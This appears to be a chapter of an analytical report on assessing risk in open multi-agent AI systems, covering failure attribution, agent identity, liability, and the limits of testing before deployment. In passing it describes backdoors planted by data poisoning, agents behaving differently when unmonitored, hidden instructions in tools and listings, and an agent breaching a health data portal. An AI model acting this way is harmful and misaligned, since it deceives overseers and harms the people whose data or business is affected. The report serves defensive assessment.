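A mesh can be stopped even if it has no arbiter. Every agent in version C has an owner who can, in principle, switch it off, and the whole mesh would stop if all the owners did. The pump maker can also stop dealing with any counterparty whose agent behaves strangely, and set hard limits on how fast its own agents act and how much they spend. These measures may be enough for a company that only wants to limit its own losses.

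Having each owner halt its own agents is a less reliable way to stop everybody. If ten owners each had a 90% chance of noticing a problem and halting their agents within the hour, and they acted independently, all ten would do so only about 35% of the time. Some problems would end once a few owners had stopped, but a shared one like the freight calendar could continue among the rest. The owners' incentives also differ. A company profiting from the arrangement has a reason to wait, and the first to leave bears the cost of leaving.

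Version A's off switch is useful only if somebody presses it in time, and an employee with 18 seconds for each decision probably won't. Much of what an open system appears to lack is already weak inside a single firm. But the owner of version A can fix this by itself. It can slow its agents down immediately, hire another reviewer, or install an automatic halt that covers all of them. In version C, the same changes would need the agreement of companies that may not know they are part of the same system.

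## Finding who is responsible

After a failure, someone has to repair the fault and someone has to pay for the damage. Suppose the pump maker receives 400 seals in the wrong diameter, and three companies deny having changed the order. The pump maker needs to know which agent introduced the wrong diameter and which company or person is responsible for that agent. Reid and colleagues call the first causal attribution and the second principal attribution. An investigator can succeed at one and fail at the other. The logs may show which agent changed the diameter even though nobody knows who owns it. Or one company may own every agent involved but be unable to tell which one made the mistake.

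### Three ways to lose the cause

Reid and colleagues list three mechanisms that prevent an outcome from being traced to its cause. The simplest is missing or mismatched records. Some companies keep no logs, and even complete logs may be hard to match if, for example, a pump maker files a purchase under one order number and the freight firm files it under another. Companies that share an agreement can fix this by adopting agent identifiers that all of them recognise, keeping a log that reveals tampering, and each signing the record of what their own agents did. A company can still sign a false record, but it can't change the record undetected after the pump turns out to have the wrong seals.

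The decisive step can be hard to find even when the record is complete. For example, if a wrong diameter appears in nine messages from four agents, most of those messages only repeat it, and one may contain a correction that a later agent ignored.

There may also be no single action that caused the harm. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 spare seals and its delivery times lengthen by a day. The stock agents of 40 companies each order 400 extra seals, which is a sensible precaution. Together they order 16,000, the manufacturer sells out, and a hospital can't get a seal for a broken pump. If any one agent had ordered nothing extra, the others would still have ordered 15,600, and the hospital would still have gone without. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. An investigator can attribute the harm only to the agents as a group.

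They think better record-keeping would fix the other two failures. That seems right when records are broken, but tests of automated attribution suggest it is too optimistic when records are complete.

### How well software finds the failing step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could find the decisive step by reading a log. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i) be the run as it would have gone with step i corrected. The decisive step is then

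i* = min{ i : Z(τ(i)) = 0 }

or the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. In the seal shortage no step meets this condition, so a tool built on the definition would have to either blame one of the 40 agents arbitrarily or give no answer.

The models read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly narrowing it to the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time on average. A different method was best at identifying the step where the error occurred, but it was right only 14.2% of the time.

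Later researchers have improved on this considerably. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how information passed from step to step, selected up to four candidate errors, and asked a model whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models an ordinary prompt. One part of the benchmark contains long logs from a hand-crafted system, and the other contains shorter logs from teams that an algorithm assembled.

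| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ordinary prompt | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary prompt | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |
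| GPT-5.6 Terra, ordinary prompt | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

Better methods and better models have each closed part of the gap. Less than a year before the newest of these results, *DoVer* (2025) reported step accuracy of only about 20% with GPT-5. The last three rows are only roughly comparable with the others, because Zheng and colleagues appear to have scored 28 hand-crafted logs, so a single log changes the result by 3.6 points. Accuracy may improve further. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 7B, and it located the failing step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated logs. Asking the same model for the answer worked at most 14.3% of the time.

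Even the method with the highest agent score in the table identifies the wrong agent in almost one case in five. That error rate is tolerable for debugging but too high to justify one company billing another.

The logs in this benchmark record the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the missing inputs kept developers from reliably attributing at least 21% of the 184 failures. On a separate set of 220 failures, a tool with full records identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With only the outputs, those rates fell to 54% and 17%. In version C, the pump maker has full records for its own four agents and at most the outputs of everyone else's.

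Low step scores may also reflect a badly posed question. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who reviewed 289 logs disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with writing code first. The study concludes that earlier benchmarks marked reasonable answers as wrong because they allowed only one. This makes the models look better, but it won't settle a dispute, since three companies could each hire an honest expert and get three different answers. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by planting the errors themselves, though real disputes have no planted error to find. *Who&When Pro* describes 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then injecting a failure.

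Some disagreements about which agent made the decisive error depend on whose duty it was to catch the mistake. Suppose the stock agent gets the diameter wrong and the orchestrator, whose job includes checking orders, lets it through. The stock agent made the decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues would name the orchestrator, because they place the decisive step where an agent responsible for catching a mistake fails to catch it. The pump maker can assign that duty in version A, but in version C nobody has it unless a contract assigns it.

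### Rerunning the failure

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators who only read a finished log can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the system to a moment before the failure, change only the suspect item in the agent's history, and let the system continue. The pump maker would return its ordering agent to the minute before the purchase, replace the wrong diameter with the right one, and see what the agent buys.

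Rerunning has helped only modestly so far, raising step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% in tests by Chen and colleagues. It is also easy to do badly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment with simulated tool failures, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have missed this. The saved files had left out the position of the random number generator, and every copy matched the original once the researchers restored that too.

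In version C, the pump maker can't restore a supplier's agent without the supplier's help, but it can rerun its own agents on a recording of the messages they received. That would show whether its ordering agent should have caught the wrong diameter. It wouldn't explain why the supplier's agent sent it.

### From an agent to its owner

Inside one company, principal attribution fails for ordinary reasons. Several people may share an account, so the log records only the account. An agent may serve many users without any record of who requested each task, or the company may never have linked the agent to a named owner. Reid and colleagues say mature technology can already fix these problems.

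An agent that deals with another company has to prove whom it acts for. The usual design starts with an identifier, which is a string that belongs to one agent, and a matching secret key held by the agent's software. The counterparty sends a random number, the software signs it with the key, and the counterparty checks the signature against a public key. This shows that the keyholder is the same one as before, but not who the keyholder is.

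A verifiable credential, which is a statement signed by an issuer, can link an agent to its owner. For example, an issuer might sign a statement that agent 4817 acts for the pump maker and may spend up to $20,000 until the end of the year. The supplier's agent checks the issuer's signature and confirms that its counterparty holds the key for 4817 and that the credential is still valid.

A credential can stop being valid at any time, because owners lower spending limits and thieves steal keys. An issuer can revoke a credential by adding it to a published list, but this affects only counterparties that check the list. If the supplier's agent checks once a day, a stolen credential could keep working for nearly a day after it is revoked. Credentials that expire after an hour shorten this delay, but the issuer has to renew them constantly. An agent whose credential has been revoked can still deal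 with anyone who doesn't ask for credentials.

Cryptography can prove who signed a statement, but the supplier must still decide whether to believe the signer. Reid and colleagues report that the standards are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists for agents in open networks. A commercial platform can vouch for the agents it hosts, but it has no incentive to vouch for one on somebody's laptop, and nobody can compel that agent's owner to get a credential. Websites had a similar problem. It eased because a few browser makers decide which certificate issuers to accept, and sites that want visitors comply. The makers of popular agent software might eventually have the same influence.

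An owner may also want to abandon an agent's identity. In *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent could keep its abilities and money while shedding the reputation, liabilities and sanctions attached to its old name, as happens with shell companies. They propose "soulbound" credentials, which nobody can transfer to another agent, so an owner could not sell a good reputation. The issuer would also have to tie each new credential to the same verified owner to stop that owner from abandoning a bad reputation and registering again.

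### One owner posing as many

When identities are easy to create, one owner can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose a public registry ranks seal sellers by their number of favourable reports, and an honest seller has 30 from real customers. A dishonest seller can register 40 agents, have each one file a favourable report on its sales agent, and take first place without selling any seals. The same attack works on any process that counts agents, including a vote.

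About 17,000 people were behind the more than 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of about 88 agents each. The count came from the cloud security company Wiz, whose researchers found Moltbook's database exposed to the internet in early 2026.

Reid and colleagues treat the count as some evidence of fabricated identities, but it is weaker evidence of deception than it seems, because a person can openly run dozens of agents and an average doesn't show who ran the most. Many of the registered agents were also probably idle. The active agents that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia studied would average only about 11 per owner if the number of owners had stayed the same. Still, the count shows that an assessor can't treat the number of agents on a network as the number of independent parties.

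The direct remedy is to allow each person only one root credential and issue all of their agents' credentials from it. Forty favourable reports that trace back to one seller would then count as one. To enforce the limit, issuers would have to rely on identity documents, phone numbers or bank cards, which Reid and colleagues say is hard to scale, and a company could still get more credentials by creating subsidiaries. Online marketplaces also look for suspicious patterns among accounts, but this depends on their holding everyone's account data.

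### What the law assigns

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider that builds a system and the deployer that uses it. A company that has someone else develop a system is still its provider if it markets the system or puts it into service under its own name. For a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must build in logging and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider.

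Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones that agents run on, have had duties since August 2, 2025. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A company should confirm which date applies to its system.

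These roles identify who is responsible for a single system. The seal shortage involves 40 deployers, and the hospital could go without its seal even if every one of them met all the duties of a deployer.

Chaffer and colleagues describe established legal doctrines that could already make a principal pay for damage its agent causes. The principal may be liable because it chose or supervised the agent carelessly, or because it had enough control over the agent, even if it was not careless. *Levels of Autonomy*, a liability paper distinct from the scale by Feng and colleagues, proposes sorting agents by autonomy to help decide who should pay. Its case study is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires a company to take responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives before the government authorises the vehicle. The public registry in version C has no such entry requirement.

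It is harder to hold anyone legally responsible for harm caused by many reasonable acts. Courts usually ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's act. This closely resembles the test for a decisive step, and none of the 40 companies in the seal shortage would meet it. Judges sometimes relax the test. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, although she couldn't identify which one had made the pills. Each maker found liable would pay damages in proportion to its market share. But she alleged that the drug was defective and that the makers had been negligent. Ordering 400 extra seals isn't negligent, so the hospital would have little basis for a claim even under a relaxed test of causation.

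### A known owner and a late warning

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't guarantee that anybody warns the victim. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which Information Age published in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

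Ownership was easy to establish here because the agent belonged to one well-known company. The portal's staff could have learned whom to call from a credential naming OpenAI, but only if they had already noticed the intrusion. Otherwise they depended on the company to tell them, which is why a duty to report needs a deadline and a designated recipient.

Reid and colleagues recommend that companies under a shared agreement require each other to report incidents, because a failure that surfaces in one company may have affected the others. In open environments, such sharing is voluntary. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor record harms only after they become public, so they include dramatic cases, like a coding agent that deleted a live database, but miss most of the subtle failures that companies discover internally. If a freight firm's agent sent wrong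 delivery dates to 99 customers, the firm could fix the fault without telling anyone, and each customer would have to investigate alone.

### Joint liability, insurance and registration

Some institutions that already deal with harm caused by groups of people can compensate victims without identifying a decisive act. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from one wrongdoer, who then has to pursue the others for their shares. Insurers can pay claims before every question of blame is settled. Registration gives the victim someone to claim from. Chaffer and colleagues cite maritime law, which has treated ships as legal entities for centuries, so a claimant can proceed against a vessel even when its owners are distant or unknown.

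The analogy holds well where agents share a framework, because the members know each other and can agree in advance who pays. It also holds for much of version C. A seal supplier is usually a company with an address and a bank account, and it can't escape a contract just because an agent negotiated it, so an assessor shouldn't assume that dealings between strangers' agents fall outside the law.

Holding an agent's owner liable doesn't work when nobody can find the owner. A court can seize a ship in port even if its owner is missing, but a self-hosted agent may have no assets the court can reach, and its owner can replace it in minutes. Joint liability then falls on whichever participants the victim can find, so a company that registered its agents properly might pay for companies that didn't.

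Insurance has a different weakness, which is that many agents can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. It expects to pay out $1 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will pay more than $2 million in well under 1% of years. If the agents all run on one model and fail together, the average is still $1 million, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $100 million. The insurer could charge more for agents that share a model, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so using a mix of models might not spread the risk by much.

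Liability and registration don't solve the seal shortage either, because no company did anything wrong. When people cause this kind of harm, the usual remedy is to limit the total. A fishing quota, for example, can protect a fish population without anyone proving which boat would have depleted it. The seal manufacturer could similarly ration seals when orders jump and reserve some for hospitals. It can do this because it receives all 40 orders. If the agents had spread their orders across dozens of sellers, probably nobody would have seen the total in time.

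## Whether tests before deployment still predict behaviour

Each of the 40 companies in the seal shortage could have tested its stock agent carefully before letting it place orders. The agent would have forecast demand, added a sensible reserve and passed. But no company's test would have included the other 39 agents, so none would have shown the manufacturer selling out.

In an ordinary assessment, the assessor assumes that the deployed system is the one they tested. This is roughly true of a company's own agents if the company retests them after each change. In an open system, most agents belong to other people, who can change them without telling anyone.

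### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the pump maker puts its ordering agent through 300 simulated purchases and the agent makes no serious mistakes. If the runs are independent and the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the pump maker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately this upper limit.

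The bound covers only purchases like the ones in the test. Let u be the share of live purchases that are of some other kind, perhaps because the supplier's agent tries to renegotiate after accepting an order. The test provides no information about those, so in the worst case they all fail. If b is the bound from the test, then

bound on the total failure rate = (1 − u)b + u

With 10% of purchases untested, this is 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or about 10.9%.

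| Share of live purchases of an untested kind | Bound after 300 clean runs | Bound after 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Ten times as much testing barely changes the lower rows. The pump maker would learn more by finding out what the unfamiliar purchases look like and testing a few. It may reasonably doubt that all of them would fail, but that doubt relies on its own judgement about how similar they are to the ones it tested, and the 300 runs don't support that judgement.

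Even the 1% figure may be too optimistic. If the tester wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one ten times, and the agent did nearly the same thing every time, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the bound rises to about 10%. The grading may also be unreliable. Testers often use a language model as the judge, and Reid and colleagues warn that a judge can make the same errors as the agents it grades. A judge that missed half of all failures at random would double the 1% bound to 2%. If it always missed one type of failure, the test would put no bound on how often that type occurs.

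Attackers can also create failures that ordinary tests won't trigger. Reid and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and colleagues, who poisoned a small fraction of the data used to fine-tune an agent's model to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. The backdoor survived later training and leaked confidential information with a success rate above 80%. An agent could complete 300 normal purchases perfectly and still have such a backdoor.

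### Twenty types of agent

If 20 types of agent trade in a market, they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At 300 runs each, testing the pairs would take 57,000 runs and testing the groups of three another 342,000. A twenty-first type would add 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. These counts don't include the different orders in which agents can act, and order greatly changed the approval rates in the lending experiment by Bajaj and colleagues.

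The pump maker wouldn't need to test every combination. If one of the 20 types is its own, that type appears in only 19 of the pairs and 171 of the groups of three. A single run with all 20 types would also include every pair. But the tester would have to work out which agents caused any failure, and even a successful run could miss a rare conflict between two of them.

Testing a whole population is also expensive because it takes many runs. A simulated day of trading might include thousands of purchases, but it counts as only one trial of whether the market runs out of seals. If a tester runs the market five times and it never runs out, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a shortage is still 45%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 runs of the entire market, all without a shortage.

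Reid and colleagues say testing can require a prohibitive amount of computing power, so existing methods rely on simplified simulations. They think this leaves a wide gap between what testers evaluate and what happens after deployment.

### What laboratories and auditors test

AI laboratories do much of their safety testing on one model at a time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and all three used capability thresholds. Under such a framework, the company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and applies stronger safeguards if the model reaches a threshold. The companies have since revised their frameworks, so an assessor who relies on one should check whether the current version covers what agents can do as a group.

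In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another measure of single models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability the model assigned to the token that appeared at position i. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, the same as for a random choice among eight tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

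Laboratories would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. About a week later, OpenAI's leaders backed limits of this kind in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). But they didn't say where that limit should be or who would check that laboratories kept to it.

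The main technical objection to using perplexity is that developers measure it before a model has finished training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also argues that the measure is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

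Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models followed the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

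Perplexity is even less informative about a group of agents. In the lending experiment, changing the order of the agents changed the decisions, but the model's perplexity stayed the same.

Still, a laboratory's safeguards apply wherever people use its hosted model, including in outside agents that the pump maker will never get to test. They are a sensible way to restrain models' most dangerous abilities, but they aren't meant to predict whether a group of ordinary agents will order too many seals.

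*Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025), by the consultancy PwC, starts from the Federal Reserve's guidance on financial models and recommends treating both each agent and the whole system as a "model" to validate. Under this approach, a company validates each agent and then tests the assembled system for problems that arise when the agents interact. It keeps a register that gives every agent, and the system itself, an ID and version. The system's entry also records how the agents depend on each other. If the company reuses an agent in another system, it has to check that the original assumptions still hold.

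This scheme would work well for versions A and B of the purchasing department. In version C, no company could assemble the system to test it, and it's hard to say what would count as a new version of the system when suppliers join and leave every day. Speed is also a problem, because banks typically take one to three months to validate a risk model. PwC says agents may not need as long, but OpenClaw's rapid spread shows how much an open system can change in a few months.

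### Testing against strangers

A company that can't test with its real counterparties can simulate a range of plausible ones, as Reid and colleagues suggest. These could include copies of the company's own agent, which are easy to make but probably less challenging than real counterparties. If the pump maker's ordering agent negotiates with a copy of itself, both are liable to read an ambiguous specification the same way, and the misunderstanding won't show up until a different model reads the specification.

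The imitation agents in a test should also include some that cheat. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which adding one persuasive adversarial agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Testing the group without such an agent would have produced a misleadingly high accuracy.

Tests with human sales staff also become less relevant once suppliers start using agents. The company may not know when that happens, because it can't force a supplier's agent to identify itself. Puzzles meant to keep software out are also becoming less effective against capable agents.

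Companies that share an agreement can test their real agents together. Reid and colleagues recommend making this mandatory, in a shared sandbox whose results every participant can see. Some failures, such as collusion and deceptive bargaining, only appear when the agents have genuinely different goals, so one company can't easily reproduce them alone. A suitable sandbox is difficult to build because it has to run agents from several companies long enough for habits to develop between them, and researchers are still working out the methods.

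### When the market changes after the test

Reid and colleagues describe a reservation agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a few other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents are competing for the same scarce slots, and they respond faster and use different strategies. The test result is now out of date, even though nobody has changed the reservation agent.

The agent may have helped change the conditions it was tested in. If it books every good restaurant table within a second of release, its competitors have to become faster too, and it no longer operates in the conditions under which it passed its tests. Machine learning researchers call this kind of prediction "performative" because acting on it changes what it was predicting.

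Tools change quickly as well. Research from the UK AI Security Institute, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that signs of AI authorship on Model Context Protocol servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A company that tested its agent in early 2025 did so with a very different set of tools, though AI-written tools aren't necessarily worse than those written by people. An attacker could also change one popular tool so that it still returns the expected data but adds hidden instructions. Every agent that used the tool would then be at risk, even if it had passed a test the day before.

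Reid and colleagues recommend updating the simulated market regularly and comparing the agent with a fixed internal baseline. To diagnose a problem, the pump maker could rerun the same 300 purchases every month and compare the results with live trading. If the agent does as well as ever on those purchases but worse in live trading, the market has probably changed. If it does worse on both, the fault is more likely to be in the agent or its tools.

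### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A test can measure an agent's capability, which is whether it can do something, or its propensity, which is how likely it is to do it in real conditions. For example, if a seller's agent produces one convincing false claim that seals are in stock, that is enough to prove the capability. Its propensity is how often it makes such claims in ordinary trading, which may depend on its instructions, how much competition it faces and whether anyone is likely to check.

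It's much harder to prove that an agent lacks a capability than that it has one. The tester would have to try every way of producing the behaviour, possibly while the agent's owner was trying to hide it. A seller's agent might quote prices honestly in a shared sandbox and lie once real money is involved, and no number of honest quotes in the sandbox would rule this out.

A company can look for this kind of change in its own agents with what Reid and colleagues call a honeypot evaluation. The tester changes only what the prompt says about the situation. One version might say that the agent is being tested, another that it is in live use and a third that nobody is monitoring it. If the pump maker's payments agent reported 2 false invoices per 1,000 under the first prompt and 30 under the third, the company would have good reason to distrust its ordinary tests.

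The pump maker can't run this test on a supplier's agent because it doesn't control the prompt. Reid and colleagues conclude that the less a company knows about the conditions its agent will face, the more it has to rely on capability tests. In practice, this means assuming that a counterparty will do anything it is able to do. That assumption is safe but not very informative when the pump maker has to buy seals from some supplier, because almost any modern language model can lie.

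### A simulated market with 300 restaurants

Microsoft has built an open-source simulator in which agents with different principals trade with each other. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) used it in *Magentic Marketplace* to create markets in which customers' agents searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were either restaurants or building contractors. All the data was synthetic, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

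Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, and a purchase counted as suitable only if it included all of them. The researchers scored it as

utility = (value × fit) − price

where fit is 1 for a suitable purchase and 0 for any other, and value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average and a restaurant with outdoor seating. Paying $18 at a suitable restaurant scores 40 − 18 = 22. Paying $15 at a restaurant without outdoor seating scores −15, even though it is cheaper. Adding up the scores of all completed purchases gives the market's consumer welfare.

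When the simulator gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, the leading companies' models did worse, but they beat a shopper who always bought the cheapest matching menu without checking the amenities.

In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to better purchases. An assessor who tested one of these agents with three search results could have badly overestimated how well it would do with 100.

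All the models also favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A tester could find this bias in a single agent by changing the order of the offers, but would need to test a market to see who benefits from it. If the pump maker's sourcing agent had the same bias, suppliers would have a reason to send a quote before checking that they stocked the right diameter.

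The researchers also wrote dishonest versions of a restaurant's description. Some had fake awards or invented reviews, some warned of food poisoning at competitors, and some contained hidden instructions telling customers' agents which restaurant to choose. Assessors could use ready-made descriptions like these to test agents against hostile counterparties.

These results are more relevant to open systems than tests on one company's team are, because the buyers and sellers had different interests. But every message went through a central server, as on an online marketplace, rather than directly between agents. Each customer had only one request, so the experiment didn't test how sellers would adapt over months of repeat business. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the harm from extra choice may come partly from their own design decisions. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer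 ones may search more thoroughly.

### From simulated markets to live ones

A simulation could leave out a lot and still be a useful guide to live behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to record its predictions before releasing the agents, then compare them with what the same agents did in a live market. Bansal and colleagues compared their simulated markets with simulated baselines, so their results can't answer this question. Yu and colleagues' predictions of how errors spread correlated highly with the results of experiments, but this doesn't show how well they would predict live behaviour. Records from Moltbook and the AI Village describe what live agents did and could help researchers build better simulations, but explaining behaviour afterwards is easier than predicting it.

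Without that comparison, an assessor should use a simulation to find failures but be much more cautious about using it to estimate how often they happen. If a simulated market runs out of seals, the company learns that a shortage is a real possibility. But the market may never run out simply because the designer gave the simulated manufacturer too many seals.

### Releasing agents in stages

Many engineers would reply that a test before deployment was never meant to be enough on its own. A careful company releases an agent to a few users, monitors the results and expands only if they are good. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend this gradual approach and suggest combining evidence from simulations, live data, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attacks. PwC compares continued monitoring to regular vehicle inspections.

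A staged release reduces the untested share that made the bound so high, because live purchases include unfamiliar ones in their true proportions. It also exposes changes in the market as they happen. For versions A and B, it solves most of the problem, because the pump maker can see every agent and reverse a release that goes badly.

Anthropic plans to let outsiders do this kind of monitoring, and to embed evaluators from several independent organisations with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes measures of how well the company oversees agents on its own systems. Anthropic can offer evaluators this access because it owns the systems. In version C, the pump maker could let evaluators see its own four agents but nobody else's.

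Staged release can also fail when harm depends on how many companies take part. Suppose the 40 companies in the seal shortage had switched on their agents one at a time. At 400 extra seals each, the first 25 would have used up the 10,000 spare seals without causing a shortage, and the twenty-sixth would have caused one. The first 25 releases would have looked successful, so the twenty-sixth company would have had no reason to expect a shortage.

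A single company may also have too little data to notice that its failure rate is rising. Suppose the pump maker places 100 orders a month and its failure rate rises from 1% to 3%. It would then expect three failures a month, but even at the old rate it would see three or more in about 8% of months, so it might need several months to be sure the rate had changed. If all 40 companies had the same problem and pooled their records, they would see about 120 failures in 4,000 orders instead of 40, and the change would be obvious within a month. But in an open market, no one is responsible for collecting those records.

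## What a revised risk assessment would contain

The pump maker can keep most of the ordinary procedure in all three versions of its purchasing department. It still has to set a boundary, list failure modes, rate them, choose controls and name someone to approve the result. But several of these steps rely on an authority that version C lacks, and the official 2026 guidance addresses that gap unevenly.

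### What the 2026 guidance has in common

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published a revised version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

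The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should extend an agent's independence in stages and withdraw it after failures. Until standards mature, they should prioritise containing and reversing mistakes over efficiency.

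Reid and colleagues sort systems by governance tier, then list possible controls for each failure and who could apply them, but they don't prescribe any. They also cite a fourth document, the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which the University of California, Berkeley published in February 2026.

The Singaporean, Five Eyes and Gradient documents make many of the same recommendations. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve consequential actions. Testers should evaluate the agents together as well as separately, and the organisation should keep monitoring them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that governance frameworks and technical practice are converging. It adds that the principles borrowed from established security engineering are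 the more mature ones, while many problems in multi-agent security remain open.

Most of the shared steps concern agents that the organisation owns. The documents differ more on what to do about everyone else's.

| | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for sorting systems | Likelihood and impact of harm in a particular use | Types of security risk | Authority that the agents share |
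| An unknown outside agent | Adds risk, because the organisation sees and controls less | Refuse access unless a trusted registry lists it | Treat it as possibly hostile and limit dealings with it |
| A system that nobody governs | Acknowledges that testing is harder across organisations | No separate category | A tier of its own |

The Five Eyes agencies recommend a central point that checks every request against policy and a single set of audit logs for all dealings between agents. Nobody could install either across the whole of version C. An organisation that followed the agencies' rule about unlisted agents would mostly avoid version C, which may be what they want. IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create different kinds of risk rather than more of the familiar ones. Only Reid and colleagues give detailed advice for a system with no common authority,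 and much of it depends on infrastructure that nobody has built.

### Fix the governance tier before the autonomy level

An assessor should first assign a governance tier to each link between agents. In version C, the pump maker's department has links in two tiers, singular and open.

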